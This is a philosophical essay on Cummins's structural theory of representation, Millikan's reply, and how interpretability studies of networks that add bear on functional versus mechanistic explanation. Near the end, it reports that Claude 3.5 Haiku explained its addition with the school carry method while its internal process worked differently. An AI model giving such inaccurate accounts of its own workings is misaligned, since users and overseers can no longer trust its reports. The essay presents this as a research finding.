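If use doesn't fix content, something about the representation itself has to. Cummins proposes that a representation represents whatever is isomorphic to it, that is, whatever has the same structure. The marks on a street map of Chicago match the streets and are arranged as the streets are. The cells of the chess grid match the squares of a board and are next to each other where the squares are. Because the map has the same structure as the city, it can stand in for the city when you plan a route.

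In his 1989 book, he held the opposite. There, the bridge programmer could make her "K-clubs" data structure represent the card by fixing a bug somewhere else. On the 1996 theory, a change elsewhere in the program can alter the data structure's target, or whether the program uses it well, but its content stays the same as long as its internal structure does. A lost tourist who uses a map of Chicago in Boston is making a mistake because the map still represents Chicago.

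In the new theory, however, a representation has no unique content. It represents everything that shares its structure, and represents all of these things equally. A street map of Chicago also represents any other town with the same layout, as well as a suitably arranged set of numbers. Cummins wrote that this "presents no problem, provided it does not make representational content indiscriminate". It did not worry him because, in his theory, the target is what singles out one thing. We can tell that the tourist has made a mistake without identifying one thing as the content of her map. It is enough to know that she is trying to find her way in Boston and that Boston is not among the things the map represents.

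Some things that people call representations don't fit this account. Cummins held that English sentences convey messages by convention, without sharing the structure of what they are about. He also accepted that a detector that simply lights up when its target is present has almost no content, because it has almost no structure. Nearly everything we learn from the light comes from knowing what it is supposed to detect. The same would be true of a feature in a neural network if it were just present or absent. On this theory, a researcher who called it a "wheel" feature would mostly be making a claim about its target, so she would need evidence of its function in the network.

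### Millikan's review

In *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan said she thought the theory was closer to her own than Cummins realised. In 1984 she had proposed that mechanisms in an organism have the function of producing items that share the structure of particular things, and that error occurs when the mechanisms fail. She suggested replacing "representation" with "isomorph" throughout his book to make the claims clearer. On her account, an isomorph is about something, and can be mistaken, only when a mechanism has produced it for a purpose, which is what Cummins calls an application. She also said that Graham Macdonald, another reviewer of the book, had shown that Cummins's objections to her theory rested on misstatements of it. For example, her theory concerns the use an item is meant to have, not every use it actually gets, so a trout that eats a harmless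 speck doesn't change what its states represent.

Her main criticism is that "has the same structure" is incomplete. In mathematics, a structure is a set of objects with certain relations between them, so one has to say which objects and relations are meant before asking whether two structures match. A paper map has indefinitely many parts and relations. One could consider the lengths of the lines, the colours of the ink, or an arbitrary list of specks on the paper. So there is no simple fact about whether a map shares its structure with Chicago.

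The chess grid has the same problem. Suppose we read each cell where P3 has a piece as standing for the square where P2 has that piece, and pair up the remaining cells and squares in any way we like. On this reading the grid matches P2 exactly, so the program made no mistake. Ruling out the reading because it ignores which squares are next to each other requires choosing which relations a reading must respect, and Millikan asks what in Cummins's theory determines that choice. As she points out, he can't appeal to how the rest of the program uses the grid, since he holds that content doesn't depend on use.

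Millikan's own answer is a *projection rule*, which pairs each possible representation with what it represents. The mechanisms that use the representations determine the rule, because evolution or learning has fitted them to read representations in that way. In the dance of the honeybee, turning the dance by twenty degrees corresponds to turning the direction of the nectar by twenty degrees relative to the sun. The whole set of possible dances shares a structure with the whole set of possible directions, though a single dance is not much like a map. Millikan thought that Cummins was looking for structure inside each representation when he should have been looking at relations between representations. She also saw no reason to exclude sentences, since "John loves Jane" differs from "Jane loves John" in a way that corresponds to a difference between two situations.

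Cummins himself spoke of schemes of representation, since an error is forced only relative to the scheme a system uses. The journal printed his reply alongside Millikan's review. He could answer that the scheme is part of how a system is built, and so is settled before the system uses any particular representation. This would preserve the distinction between content and target, because a program with a fixed scheme can still put the wrong grid in a variable. But it is hard to see what could make a scheme the system's own except the way its parts are built to respond to the representations.

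The robot shows why. Suppose the four-state device has the job of representing the robot's heading, and it goes into state B when the robot is facing west. The target is west. The device's structure fits east and west equally well, so by the 1996 theory B represents both, and the state is not an error. Yet the robot will turn a quarter circle anticlockwise to find north and end up facing south. We can call the state an error only if we appeal to what the wheels are built to do with B. This is a use, though a general one that still allows particular mistakes, so Millikan's theory handles this case better.

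Millikan's theory doesn't derive content from shared structure alone either. Shea (2010) points out in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that if any mapping will do, any two sets with the same number of members are isomorphic. The function of the mechanism then largely determines content, and the isomorphism contributes little.

A second criticism of Cummins concerns targets. According to Millikan, he proposed to explain what a mechanism is "intended" to represent by a theory of natural functions, and her own theory was one candidate. He would need something beyond his 1975 definition, which gives a part only the functions it can perform, so a mechanism that makes forced errors wouldn't have the function of representing its target. But if he takes the functions from natural selection, his own objection about the frog applies to him. Where flies and specks always occur together, selection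 history can't determine whether the frog's target is flies or specks. He has moved the problem from contents to targets, which is progress only if functions are easier to determine than contents.

Cummins also allowed a representation to be correct even if the system couldn't read it, for instance because it was upside down. Millikan found it odd that a correct representation could make the system that used it break down. Cummins accepted this consequence because he thought that a representation had to have content before a system could learn to use it.

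### Content that nobody has used yet

Galileo's diagrams again give an example. When a body's acceleration isn't uniform, one side of his triangle becomes a curve. The area under the curve still represents the distance, and Galileo could draw such figures accurately in some cases, but mathematicians of his day had no way to compare their areas with others. As Cummins puts it in *More about Error*, they couldn't exploit these representations. Cummins's other example comes from neural networks. Smolensky had shown by 1987 how to spread a complex structure, such as the parse of a sentence, over the activity of many units. For several years afterwards, it remained an open question how far a network could use structure encoded this way.

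In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), Cummins, Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues used such cases to argue that cognitive science needs the notion of unexploited content, which is content that a representation has but that the system containing it can't currently use. They also argued that teleosemantic theories such as Millikan's, which explain content by the functions of the mechanisms involved, can't accommodate this notion.

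Suppose a rat has used an internal map of a field to go from its nest to the food and from its nest to the water, but can't yet work out how to go from the food to the water. One day it learns to do so. The obvious explanation is that the map already showed where the food and the water lay in relation to each other, and the rat learned to use this information. But if the map had only the contents that the rat or its ancestors had put to use, it must have gained this content when the rat learned the route, so the content couldn't help to explain the learning. Cummins had already allowed for this kind of learning in 1996, when he distinguished ways in which learning can improve performance. A learner may acquire a better stock of representations, or become better at using the stock it has, or at reasoning. Psychologists who disagree about children's mistakes with arithmetic word problems are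 partly disagreeing about which of these changes with age. Some think the children can't yet represent the problem, and others think they can but process it badly.

A defender of Millikan could say that a projection rule covers more than past uses. Bees can understand a dance that no bee has performed before, because the rule applies to every possible dance. If the rat's brain is built to read places off the map, the rule assigns places to the food and the water, and their relation to each other follows. This is a good answer for the rat, but it is less convincing for Galileo's curved figures, because no one had yet been able to use their areas, and a rule for reading lengths doesn't obviously assign a meaning to areas.

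The other way to resist is to say that unused structure, like the ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond, is not yet content. Cummins would have to say that the ripples do have content if they share the letters' structure, since on his theory use adds nothing to content. But nothing in the pond has the job of representing letters, so the ripples have no target and can't be right or wrong about the letters. The rat's map has a target, the field, and it was accurate about the way from the food to the water before the rat could follow that route.

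## A worked case: neural networks that add

Cummins's adding machine had a designer who knew what each part was for, but small neural networks can learn to add from examples alone. Researchers have worked out in some detail how several of them do it. These networks suit his account well because addition is his own example and nobody decided in advance what their internal states should stand for.

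### Cummins on connectionist networks

Cummins wrote *Meaning and Mental Representation* about theories that treat thinking as symbol manipulation, and he left connectionism to a brief final chapter. But early in the book he found it unsurprising that connectionists mostly deny that mental symbols are like language, because a network's steps involve single units and not the patterns that have meanings. The rules of logic can use the "if" and "then" in a sentence because they operate on the sentence. If a network never operates on its symbols as wholes, a sentence-like structure would be of no use to it.

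Two years later he and a colleague argued that most connectionist research nevertheless shares the basic assumptions of the computational theory. They thought people overlook this because they confuse the theory with one version of it, which holds that thinking takes place in a language-like code. They allowed that a connectionist could reject the assumptions, but said this would be a radical departure.

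The Tower Bridge formula requires only states that the machine turns into other states and an interpretation that makes the results correct. It doesn't refer to symbols or rules, so a pattern of activation can represent a number in the same sense as a calculator's display does, if someone can find the interpretation. Finding the program is harder, because its steps have to be functions on patterns, while the network's own steps are multiplications and additions in single units.

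### Numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network used for language models, to add modulo 113, using about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number entered the network as a separate label without digits, so at the start 7 was no more like 8 than like 90. The network had a single layer with two parts. In the first, a mechanism called attention brought together information about the two numbers. The second had 512 units, each of which output zero when its total input was negative.

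The network soon got all its training sums right and nearly all the others wrong. It started to get the others right only after thousands more rounds of training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the early stage to rote learning. They point out that a network's internal complexity often falls just as it begins to generalise, which suggests that something simpler has replaced the memorised examples. In the early stage the network wasn't an adding machine by Cummins's definition, even though it answered every training sum correctly, because the definition also covers what *would* happen if someone entered a different pair of numbers.

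By the end of training, the network had placed the numbers on circles. A number's *embedding* is the list of activations that the network assigns to it on entry, and certain directions in these lists held the cosine and sine of an angle. The method is easiest to follow with addition modulo 5, where each step from one number to the next is a turn of 72°. To add 3 and 4:

1. Find the angles of the two numbers, which are 216° and 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95.
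2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle without working out the angle. The cosine of *x* + *y* is cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which is −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81. The sine is sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*, which is −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59. These belong to the angle 144°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its own angle and 144°. The answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The highest score goes to 2, which is right, because 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 − 5 = 2.

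The third step suits a network's output layer. The cosine of the difference is the cosine of 144° times the cosine of the answer's angle, plus the product of the two sines. The answer's angle never changes, so its cosine and sine can be fixed weights.

One circle isn't enough for 113 numbers. Neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The frequency is how many steps round the circle the point moves when the number goes up by one, so each circle puts the numbers in a different order. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5. The next number up scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97 on the five circles, or about −2 in all.

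### The evidence and how it fits Cummins's scheme

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see how performance changes. They measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. The output layer reads the 512 units mainly along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing these units' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3 per cent and didn't change the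 accuracy.

In Cummins's terms, the capacity is adding modulo 113. The simpler capacities are placing a number on a circle, combining two angles, and scoring an answer by how close its angle is to the combined angle. The organisation is a sequence of these steps, which the network runs at five frequencies in parallel before adding the scores. Under the interpretation, the input labels stand for two numbers, the highest-scoring output stands for their sum, and a point on a circle stands for a number or a partial result.

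Cummins wanted an analysis to end in less sophisticated capacities than the one it started with. Explaining addition by multiplying sines and cosines meets that standard if sophistication depends on what the parts can already do. The network's units only multiply and add activations, whereas the network had to learn to add numbers that arrive as arbitrary labels. The explanation may look odd because most people learn about sines and cosines years after they learn to add, but different things are simple for a child and for a network.

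The scheme fits the second step less neatly. The attention mechanism and hundreds of units together produce something close to the products of cosines and sines. Each unit contributes a mixture of terms, and none does the multiplication alone. Cummins never required each capacity in an analysis to belong to its own component, so this isn't an objection to the analysis. But "multiply the cosines" describes what many units do together, so that box in his flow chart doesn't correspond to any single unit.

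The fit is also approximate, with the five-cosine formula accounting for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. For Cummins this is normal for a representation, since he thought representations should be tested like any other mathematical model, and scientists use statistics to decide how well a model fits. In the chapter after *Interpretational Semantics*, he also remarks that nearly all computational processes have "side effects" that are irrelevant to the logic of the program. The ablations give good reason to regard the other 5 per cent as side effects, because the network does better at addition without it. But someone who wanted to explain this network's exact scores, including its small uncertainties, would have to count the 5 per cent as part of what the network does.

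Circles turn up regularly in other networks too. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition, from 2022 to 2025, in which training led to a circular arrangement. This goes against neural collapse, a well-known prediction about trained classifiers, which says that a network sorting inputs into 113 classes should spread the classes over 112 dimensions. A circle needs only two, and it keeps the numbers in cyclic order, so adding one is always a rotation by the same angle.

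The same paper reports that the circle usually appears in the output layer before the embeddings settle. If the output weights lay on a circle and the embeddings didn't, we could read the answers as points on a circle, but the network's treatment of its inputs wouldn't yet match that reading. Cummins would say that the network simulates addition badly at that stage and so represents numbers only to a small degree. Nanda and colleagues found the same kind of gradual change in their network. The circles were forming well before the sudden improvement on unseen sums, which came when training removed the remaining memorised answers.

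### A second method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and found another. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with attention fixed to give the two numbers equal weight. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains the effect of fixing attention. To find the combined angle, a clock network has to multiply parts of one embedding by parts of the other, and attention can do this if its weights vary with the input. With fixed attention, the rest of the network gets only the sum of the two embeddings.

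Adding two points on a circle as arrows gives an arrow that points halfway between them. In the earlier example, 3 + 4 modulo 5, the points are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). Their midpoint is (−0.25, −0.77), which is 0.81 from the centre at 252°, halfway between 216° and 288°. The sums 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 also equal 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 72° on the circle itself, and the midpoint for 0 + 2 is also at 72° but only 0.31 from the centre. Because 72° and 252° are opposite directions, all three midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the five possible sums has its own line, so to add, the network has to compute which line the midpoint is on.

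The result must not depend on which end of the line the midpoint is on. Taking the absolute value ensures this by dropping any minus sign. Two units that turn negative sums into zero can compute an absolute value if one passes on the positive values and the other passes on the negative ones with the sign reversed.

The pizza method works poorly when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and gives only a weak indication of direction. On the circle with frequency 1, for example, two numbers that differ by 29 modulo 59 have a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre. A network has to rely on its other circles for such pairs. At frequency 15, the same two numbers have a midpoint 0.39 from the centre.

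The clock method doesn't have this problem, because the combined angle is equally clear for every pair. Zhong and colleagues used this difference as one way to tell which method a network had learned. Their *distance irrelevance* measures how little the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Their other measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. In a pizza network the responses are the same, because the network uses only the sum of the embeddings.

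| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | adding modulo *p* | adding modulo *p* |
| Simpler capacities | placing numbers on circles, multiplying cosines and sines, scoring answers by angle | placing numbers on circles, averaging two points, finding the line a midpoint is on |
| Organisation | one sequence for each frequency, with the scores added | the same, with other frequencies covering pairs that are opposite on one circle |
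| Interpretation of the middle state | its angle stands for the sum | its line through the centre stands for the sum, and its distance from the centre stands for nothing |

The pizza method's weakness is evidence of which method a network uses, just as the extra time that repeated addition takes is evidence of which method Cummins's multiplying machine uses. Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes in a network's design or random starting weights could change which method it learned, and that some networks used both in parallel.

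### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify any number from 0 to 14, for example, from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. This method doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime and can't be split into smaller factors.

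A number's position on a circle is close to a remainder. At frequency 15, adding 4 to a number moves its point 60 steps round a circle of 59, which is one full turn plus just over 6°. So a unit that is strongly active for one number is also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Units with this frequency respond to roughly where a number falls in a cycle of 59 ÷ 15, or about 3.93. Units with other frequencies have cycles of other lengths, and only the right answer fits all the cycles well.

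The paper finds groups of units that behave like this in one of the pizza networks from *The Clock and the Pizza*, and also in a clock network. *On the geometry and topology of representations* uses a different method and reaches a similar conclusion, that the two kinds of network are equivalent. It treats all the units with the same frequency as a single object and compares the shapes that these objects trace out.

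Both claims can be true. Cummins pointed out that different causal structures can carry out the same computation. If the analysis stops at "find several approximate remainders and choose the answer that fits them all", the two kinds of network have the same analysis. If it also covers how each kind finds a remainder, the analyses differ, since one multiplies and the other averages. The more abstract analysis applies to more networks, but only the more detailed one can explain why pizza networks have trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

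Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They add that "the same interpretation" makes sense only at a chosen level of abstraction, because a definition that ignores levels has absurd results. By their rule, the clock and pizza algorithms differ at the level of multiplying and averaging, because a network could do either without the other.

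They also tried to detect whether networks used the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithms were. They wrote six programs for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted the numbers. They turned each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each, all of which were right at least 96 per cent of the time. They scored pairs of programs by whether the internal activations of their networks were as similar as those of networks running the same program. The four sorting programs had an average score of 0.43 with each other and only 0.01 with the counting programs. This suggests that sameness of method can be a matter of degree, as Cummins thought simulation was. The test is easier than deciding between the clock and pizza algorithms, since the researchers knew the right answers in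 advance.

### Which number a point stands for

The circles also bring back the rival readings of a device that adds modulo a prime number, which come from multiplying all the numbers in a correct reading by the same amount. Take the circle with frequency 15 in a network that adds modulo 59. The number 1 is 15 steps round this circle, and the number 4 is one step round. So the point one step round could stand for 4, the number that the network puts there. It could also stand for 1, if you take the embedding to multiply each number by 15 before placing it and the output layer to undo this at the end by multiplying by 4. (This works because 15 × 4 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59.)

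In the four-state device, a reading of this kind looked contrived because the natural reading was simpler. Here neither reading is clearly simpler. The first has a simple embedding but puts the numbers in an unusual order on the circle. The second keeps the numbers in their usual order but has a multiplication at each end. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses the second kind of reading, which it calls remapping, to compare units. After remapping, units from the pizza network look identical to simple ones.

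Having two readings of a point does little harm to the explanation, because both describe the same turns of the same circle and lead to the right answer. It would matter if someone claimed that a unit "represents 4" and took this as a fact about the unit that ruled out its representing 1. The network's structure does determine how the points are related, such as which point two others together lead to.

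### How language models add

Language models are trained to do more than add, and they have to give ordinary sums, not sums modulo a prime. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three medium-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' activations for a number were well described by a straight line, along which position grows with the number, combined with four circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, so they called the combination a generalised helix.

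For example, take 36 + 59. On the circle that repeats every 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add to 342°, the position for 95. The number 195 has the same position, so the line is needed to distinguish them. The circles that repeat more often help because neighboring numbers on this one are only 3.6° apart.

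To test whether the models used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with the values the helix predicted and checked whether the models still gave the right answer. They mostly did, about as well as one could expect from so few numbers per activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use the clock method. The capacity is adding two numbers below 100, and the simpler capacities that make it up are placing numbers on the helix, combining two positions and reading off the answer. Some layers combine the positions and later ones read off the answer. The interpretation maps positions on the helix to numbers. The combining step is again the weak point. Kantamneni and Tegmark had good evidence that certain layers take in the positions of the two numbers and output the position of the sum, but they couldn't isolate the trigonometry in between. That part of the analysis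 therefore identifies which function those layers satisfy, but not how they compute it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, includes the same sum, 36 + 59. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the model out of features that are easier to interpret, and traced how those features affected one another on the way to the answer. They found two parallel pathways. One combines approximate sizes, using features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60, and leads to a feature for sums around 92. The other deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to one for sums ending in 5. The pathways meet near the output, and 95 is the number that fits both.

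The capacity is the same as before, but the simpler capacities are estimating a sum and remembering a last digit. The organisation is two parallel processes and a step that combines them. No state stands for a carried 1, so a researcher who looked for one because the school method needs it would not find it. Many states stand for sets of numbers, such as those that end in 5, rather than single numbers. Cummins's formula allows this, because an interpretation can map a state to anything that appears as an argument or value of some function. But the last-digit pathway simulates addition modulo 10, and only both pathways together simulate ordinary addition.

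The analysis also predicts that a model that works this way should make more errors of ten than errors of three or four. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by exactly ten. A person who forgets to carry also makes errors of ten, so this pattern wouldn't distinguish the two methods, but it could distinguish either from rough guessing.

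The two studies may be describing similar things. The circle that repeats every 10 carries the same information as last-digit features, and the line carries the same information as rough sizes. The studies differ on how the model gets the last digit. In one, it adds angles, and in the other it uses something like a table, with an entry for 6 and 9. They studied different models, so both could be right. Beckmann and Queloz count it as a kind of understanding when a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a principle that connects them. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to rely partly on memorised facts and partly on such a principle. Children who learn column addition also memorise the sums of single digits, but they learn to carry, which the model does not do.

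When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers had found a different process inside the model. They suggested that it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition by producing correct answers. Cummins would treat explaining addition and doing it as two capacities, each needing its own analysis. The model's explanations are outputs too, and by themselves they are poor evidence of how it produced its other outputs.

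Cummins's scheme fits a third account most loosely. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied several language models, including Llama3-8B, and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual units respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or an operand with a certain last digit, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. For example, one unit in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. No unit is reliable alone, but the right answer usually gets the highest total score.

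A bag of heuristics is a functional analysis of addition, since it explains that capacity by simpler ones, and the simpler ones differ in type from addition. But their organisation is little more than adding up votes, so by Cummins's measures the analysis is poor even if it is true. The source of a wrong answer is also harder to find. Cummins noted that when a mathematical model fails, the failure often can't be traced to any particular part. This happens, for example, when a sum comes out wrong because forty units each shifted the result slightly in the wrong direction.

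It is also harder to say which function such a model simulates. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, Llama3.1-8B got 98 per cent of the sums right, GPT-J about 80 per cent and Pythia-6.9B about 77 per cent. Like Cummins's faulty adding machine, GPT-J can be described as an imperfect adder or as a perfect simulator of whatever function its heuristics compute. We can use the first description to explain what the model is mostly good for, but we would need the second to predict which sums it gets wrong.

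## Is this functional analysis or mechanistic explanation?

Kantamneni and Tegmark identified which layers of a language model combine two numbers, but not how those layers do the trigonometry. Whether this leaves their explanation unfinished depends on what kind of explanation it is. A functional analysis can be complete once it identifies the simpler capacities and how they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that explains what a whole does by the organisation and activities of its components, so it must also identify the parts that carry out those capacities.

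For example, a psychologist might say that you recognise faces by storing descriptions of the people you have met and comparing each face you see with those descriptions. A neuroscientist would want to add that part of the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, stores these descriptions.

### Sketches of mechanisms

Piccinini and the philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2011 that the psychologist and the neuroscientist give the same kind of explanation, but the psychologist's is less complete. Craver had used the term "mechanism sketch" for a model of a mechanism that leaves gaps, or covers them with vague words such as "control" and "process". He and Piccinini claimed that every functional analysis is such a sketch, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation when someone fills in the missing structures. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing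 their paper, concludes that psychology isn't independent of neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

Their main reason is that you can divide a capacity in many ways that explain nothing. You could analyse adding into two steps, finding the number one below the sum and then adding 1. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain how your calculator adds unless some part of the calculator finds that first number. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, a paper in *Erkenntnis*, quotes their conclusion that a genuine sub-capacity "must be exhibited by specific components or specific configurations of components".

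Cummins had already accepted part of this. By 2000 he required a complete theory to show how the system realises the capacities that an analysis ends with. So the dispute is about how closely the steps of an analysis have to match parts, and whether an analysis explains anything before someone finds the match.

*The Distinctness Question* is sympathetic to Piccinini and Craver, but makes two objections. First, when you analyse a cook's capacity to follow a recipe into capacities such as reading and recognising ingredients, you ascribe all of them to the whole cook. A mechanistic explanation ascribes capacities to parts, so this analysis can't be an unfinished version of one. The claim that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms could at most cover analyses into components, like the face store. Second, Piccinini and Craver argue from how psychologists *ought* to support their theories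 to what those theories *are*. The history of psychology would give better evidence if it showed that psychologists had gradually replaced their functional terms with names of neural structures.

A commenter on the blog post defended task analysis with the example of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who modelled how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. They predicted with about 90 per cent accuracy what people would do. That accuracy would be a remarkable accident if their way of dividing up the task were arbitrary, even though their analysis doesn't mention the brain.

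### Explaining without locating

In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Daniel Weiskopf argues against the mechanists that a model can be a good explanation even if its components don't match any localised part of the brain. Craver had argued that if the boxes in a flow chart don't correspond to real components, the chart only redescribes the capacity or guesses at how it might work. Weiskopf replies that evidence about capacities can also turn a guess into a well-supported account. For example, if a psychologist breaks down a child's ability to do division into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add, she can test whether the child has those abilities.

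Some of Weiskopf's examples do have components, but not ones that anyone could find in the brain. In 1992 John Hummel and Irving Biederman published a model of how people recognise objects by their arrangement of simple shapes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones. Some of its units have to be active at exactly the same moment, so Hummel and Biederman connected them by links that carry signals infinitely fast, which they knew was physically impossible. Even so, as with people, changing an object's size or reversing it left to right made little difference to the model's performance, while rotating the picture made recognition worse. Weiskopf thinks something in the brain does what the links do, but isn't itself a link.

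Weiskopf accepts that some such models are early drafts of mechanistic ones. In others, he thinks, each component groups together whatever does a certain job, and these groups cut across anatomical boundaries. Adding detail to these models divides the jobs more finely but never produces a list of anatomical parts.

This is a convincing defence of psychology, but neural networks are different. Weiskopf describes two models of how people sort things into categories. ALCOVE compares a new object with every example it has stored, while SUSTAIN can also compare it with averages of groups of examples. Psychologists decide between such models mostly through behavioural experiments, because they can't read stored examples out of a brain. In a trained network, the researcher can inspect and change every number. She may still find that functions cut across units and layers, but if she explains the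 network without looking inside, she is ignoring evidence that is easy to get.

### What the task adds

In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) concedes more to the mechanists than Weiskopf does, but thinks that the argument succeeds only for some explanations. It fails for general explanations of a type of behaviour, because different structures might produce the same behaviour in different individuals. It also fails when we ask why one thing happened rather than another.

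In a memory experiment in the 1960s, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, showed them one more number, and asked them to pull one lever if it had been on the list and another if it hadn't. If people went through a list of six numbers in memory and stopped at a match, they would check three and a half on average when the number was there and all six when it wasn't, so "yes" answers would be faster. Sternberg found that "yes" and "no" answers were equally fast, and concluded that people check the whole list either way. We can see that this explains the equal times without knowing anything about neurons.

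But a complete explanation of one person's response on one occasion must cover everything that made a difference to it, including the parts involved. Rumana argues that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation then describe the same things, unless functional analysis also describes something outside the mechanism.

Rumana's candidate for this is the task. Whether a lever pull is correct depends on what the marks on the paper mean, which numbers were on the list and what Sternberg told people to do, none of which is part of the person pulling the lever. To explain how people get the answer *right*, one has to show that their internal steps correspond to the structure of the task. People register the marks, then the numbers, then whether the test number was on the list. This is close to Cummins's Tower Bridge picture, which also needs an upper span that one can define without mentioning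 the machine. The mechanism may have many more steps than the task, as when people keep checking after they have found a match.

Rumana presents this only as a conditional. If a task is nothing more than what a mechanism does, or what natural selection favoured it for doing, then the task adds nothing and the mechanists are right. It is hard to believe that addition modulo 113 depends on the mechanism, since the right answers would be the same if nobody had trained a network to find them. The case for the task's independence is weaker for abilities like recognising faces, if Cummins was right to fear that we can specify them only by pointing to what people do.

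### Where philosophers place interpretability

Most philosophers who have written about mechanistic interpretability treat it as a search for mechanistic explanations. The more common methods of explaining AI systems answer narrow questions, such as which features of a photograph most affected how a system classified it. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that such answers don't add up to an understanding of how the system works, and so don't tell us what it will do in new situations. They propose studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, by looking for patterns, breaking functions down, locating them and manipulating the parts. Marcin Rabiza (2024) also recommends discovery strategies from the life sciences.

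Their best example is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. If you stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing hadn't predicted this, and highlighting the label as the part of the picture that influenced the answer wouldn't explain why it did. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

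This is a good argument for looking inside networks, but it doesn't clearly favour mechanistic explanation over functional analysis, because the CLIP explanation is both. It explains the classification of objects by a simpler capacity, responding to a thing or its name, and it identifies which units have that capacity. A researcher can also use a biologist's methods without producing a full mechanistic explanation, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with addition.

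Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, so by their definition it is mechanistic explanation. Falsifiability doesn't separate the field from functional analysis, because functional analyses can be falsified too. Sternberg's account, for example, would have been false if "yes" answers had been faster. The causal requirement does more to separate them, since it excludes a probe that shows only that some information is present in the activations. But if the definition demands a complete mechanism, it excludes much of the field's best work, and if it allows gaps, it includes sketches of mechanisms. The definition is probably best read as describing the field's aim, which Williams and colleagues also describe in these terms.

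Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a part. Kästner and Crook include anything that serves a specific function, even a representation spread over many units. Weiskopf had objected to a similar move by the philosopher Stuart Glennan. A heart can't beat unless its chambers and valves are in the right places, and Weiskopf thinks "part" should stay close to things we can locate in this way. If properties of the whole system can be parts, we learn very little about a model by calling it mechanistic.

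Networks weaken this objection, because the location of their parts in space doesn't matter. Engineers can copy the same weights onto different chips, and interpretability researchers don't ask which transistors hold them. Locating a function in a network means identifying which of the network's numbers, or which combinations of them, carry it out. The claim still has content, since researchers can test it by changing just those numbers and seeing whether the function disappears. But these explanations are more abstract than those of neuroscience, because they are mechanistic about the computation and not about the hardware.

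### Finding the parts

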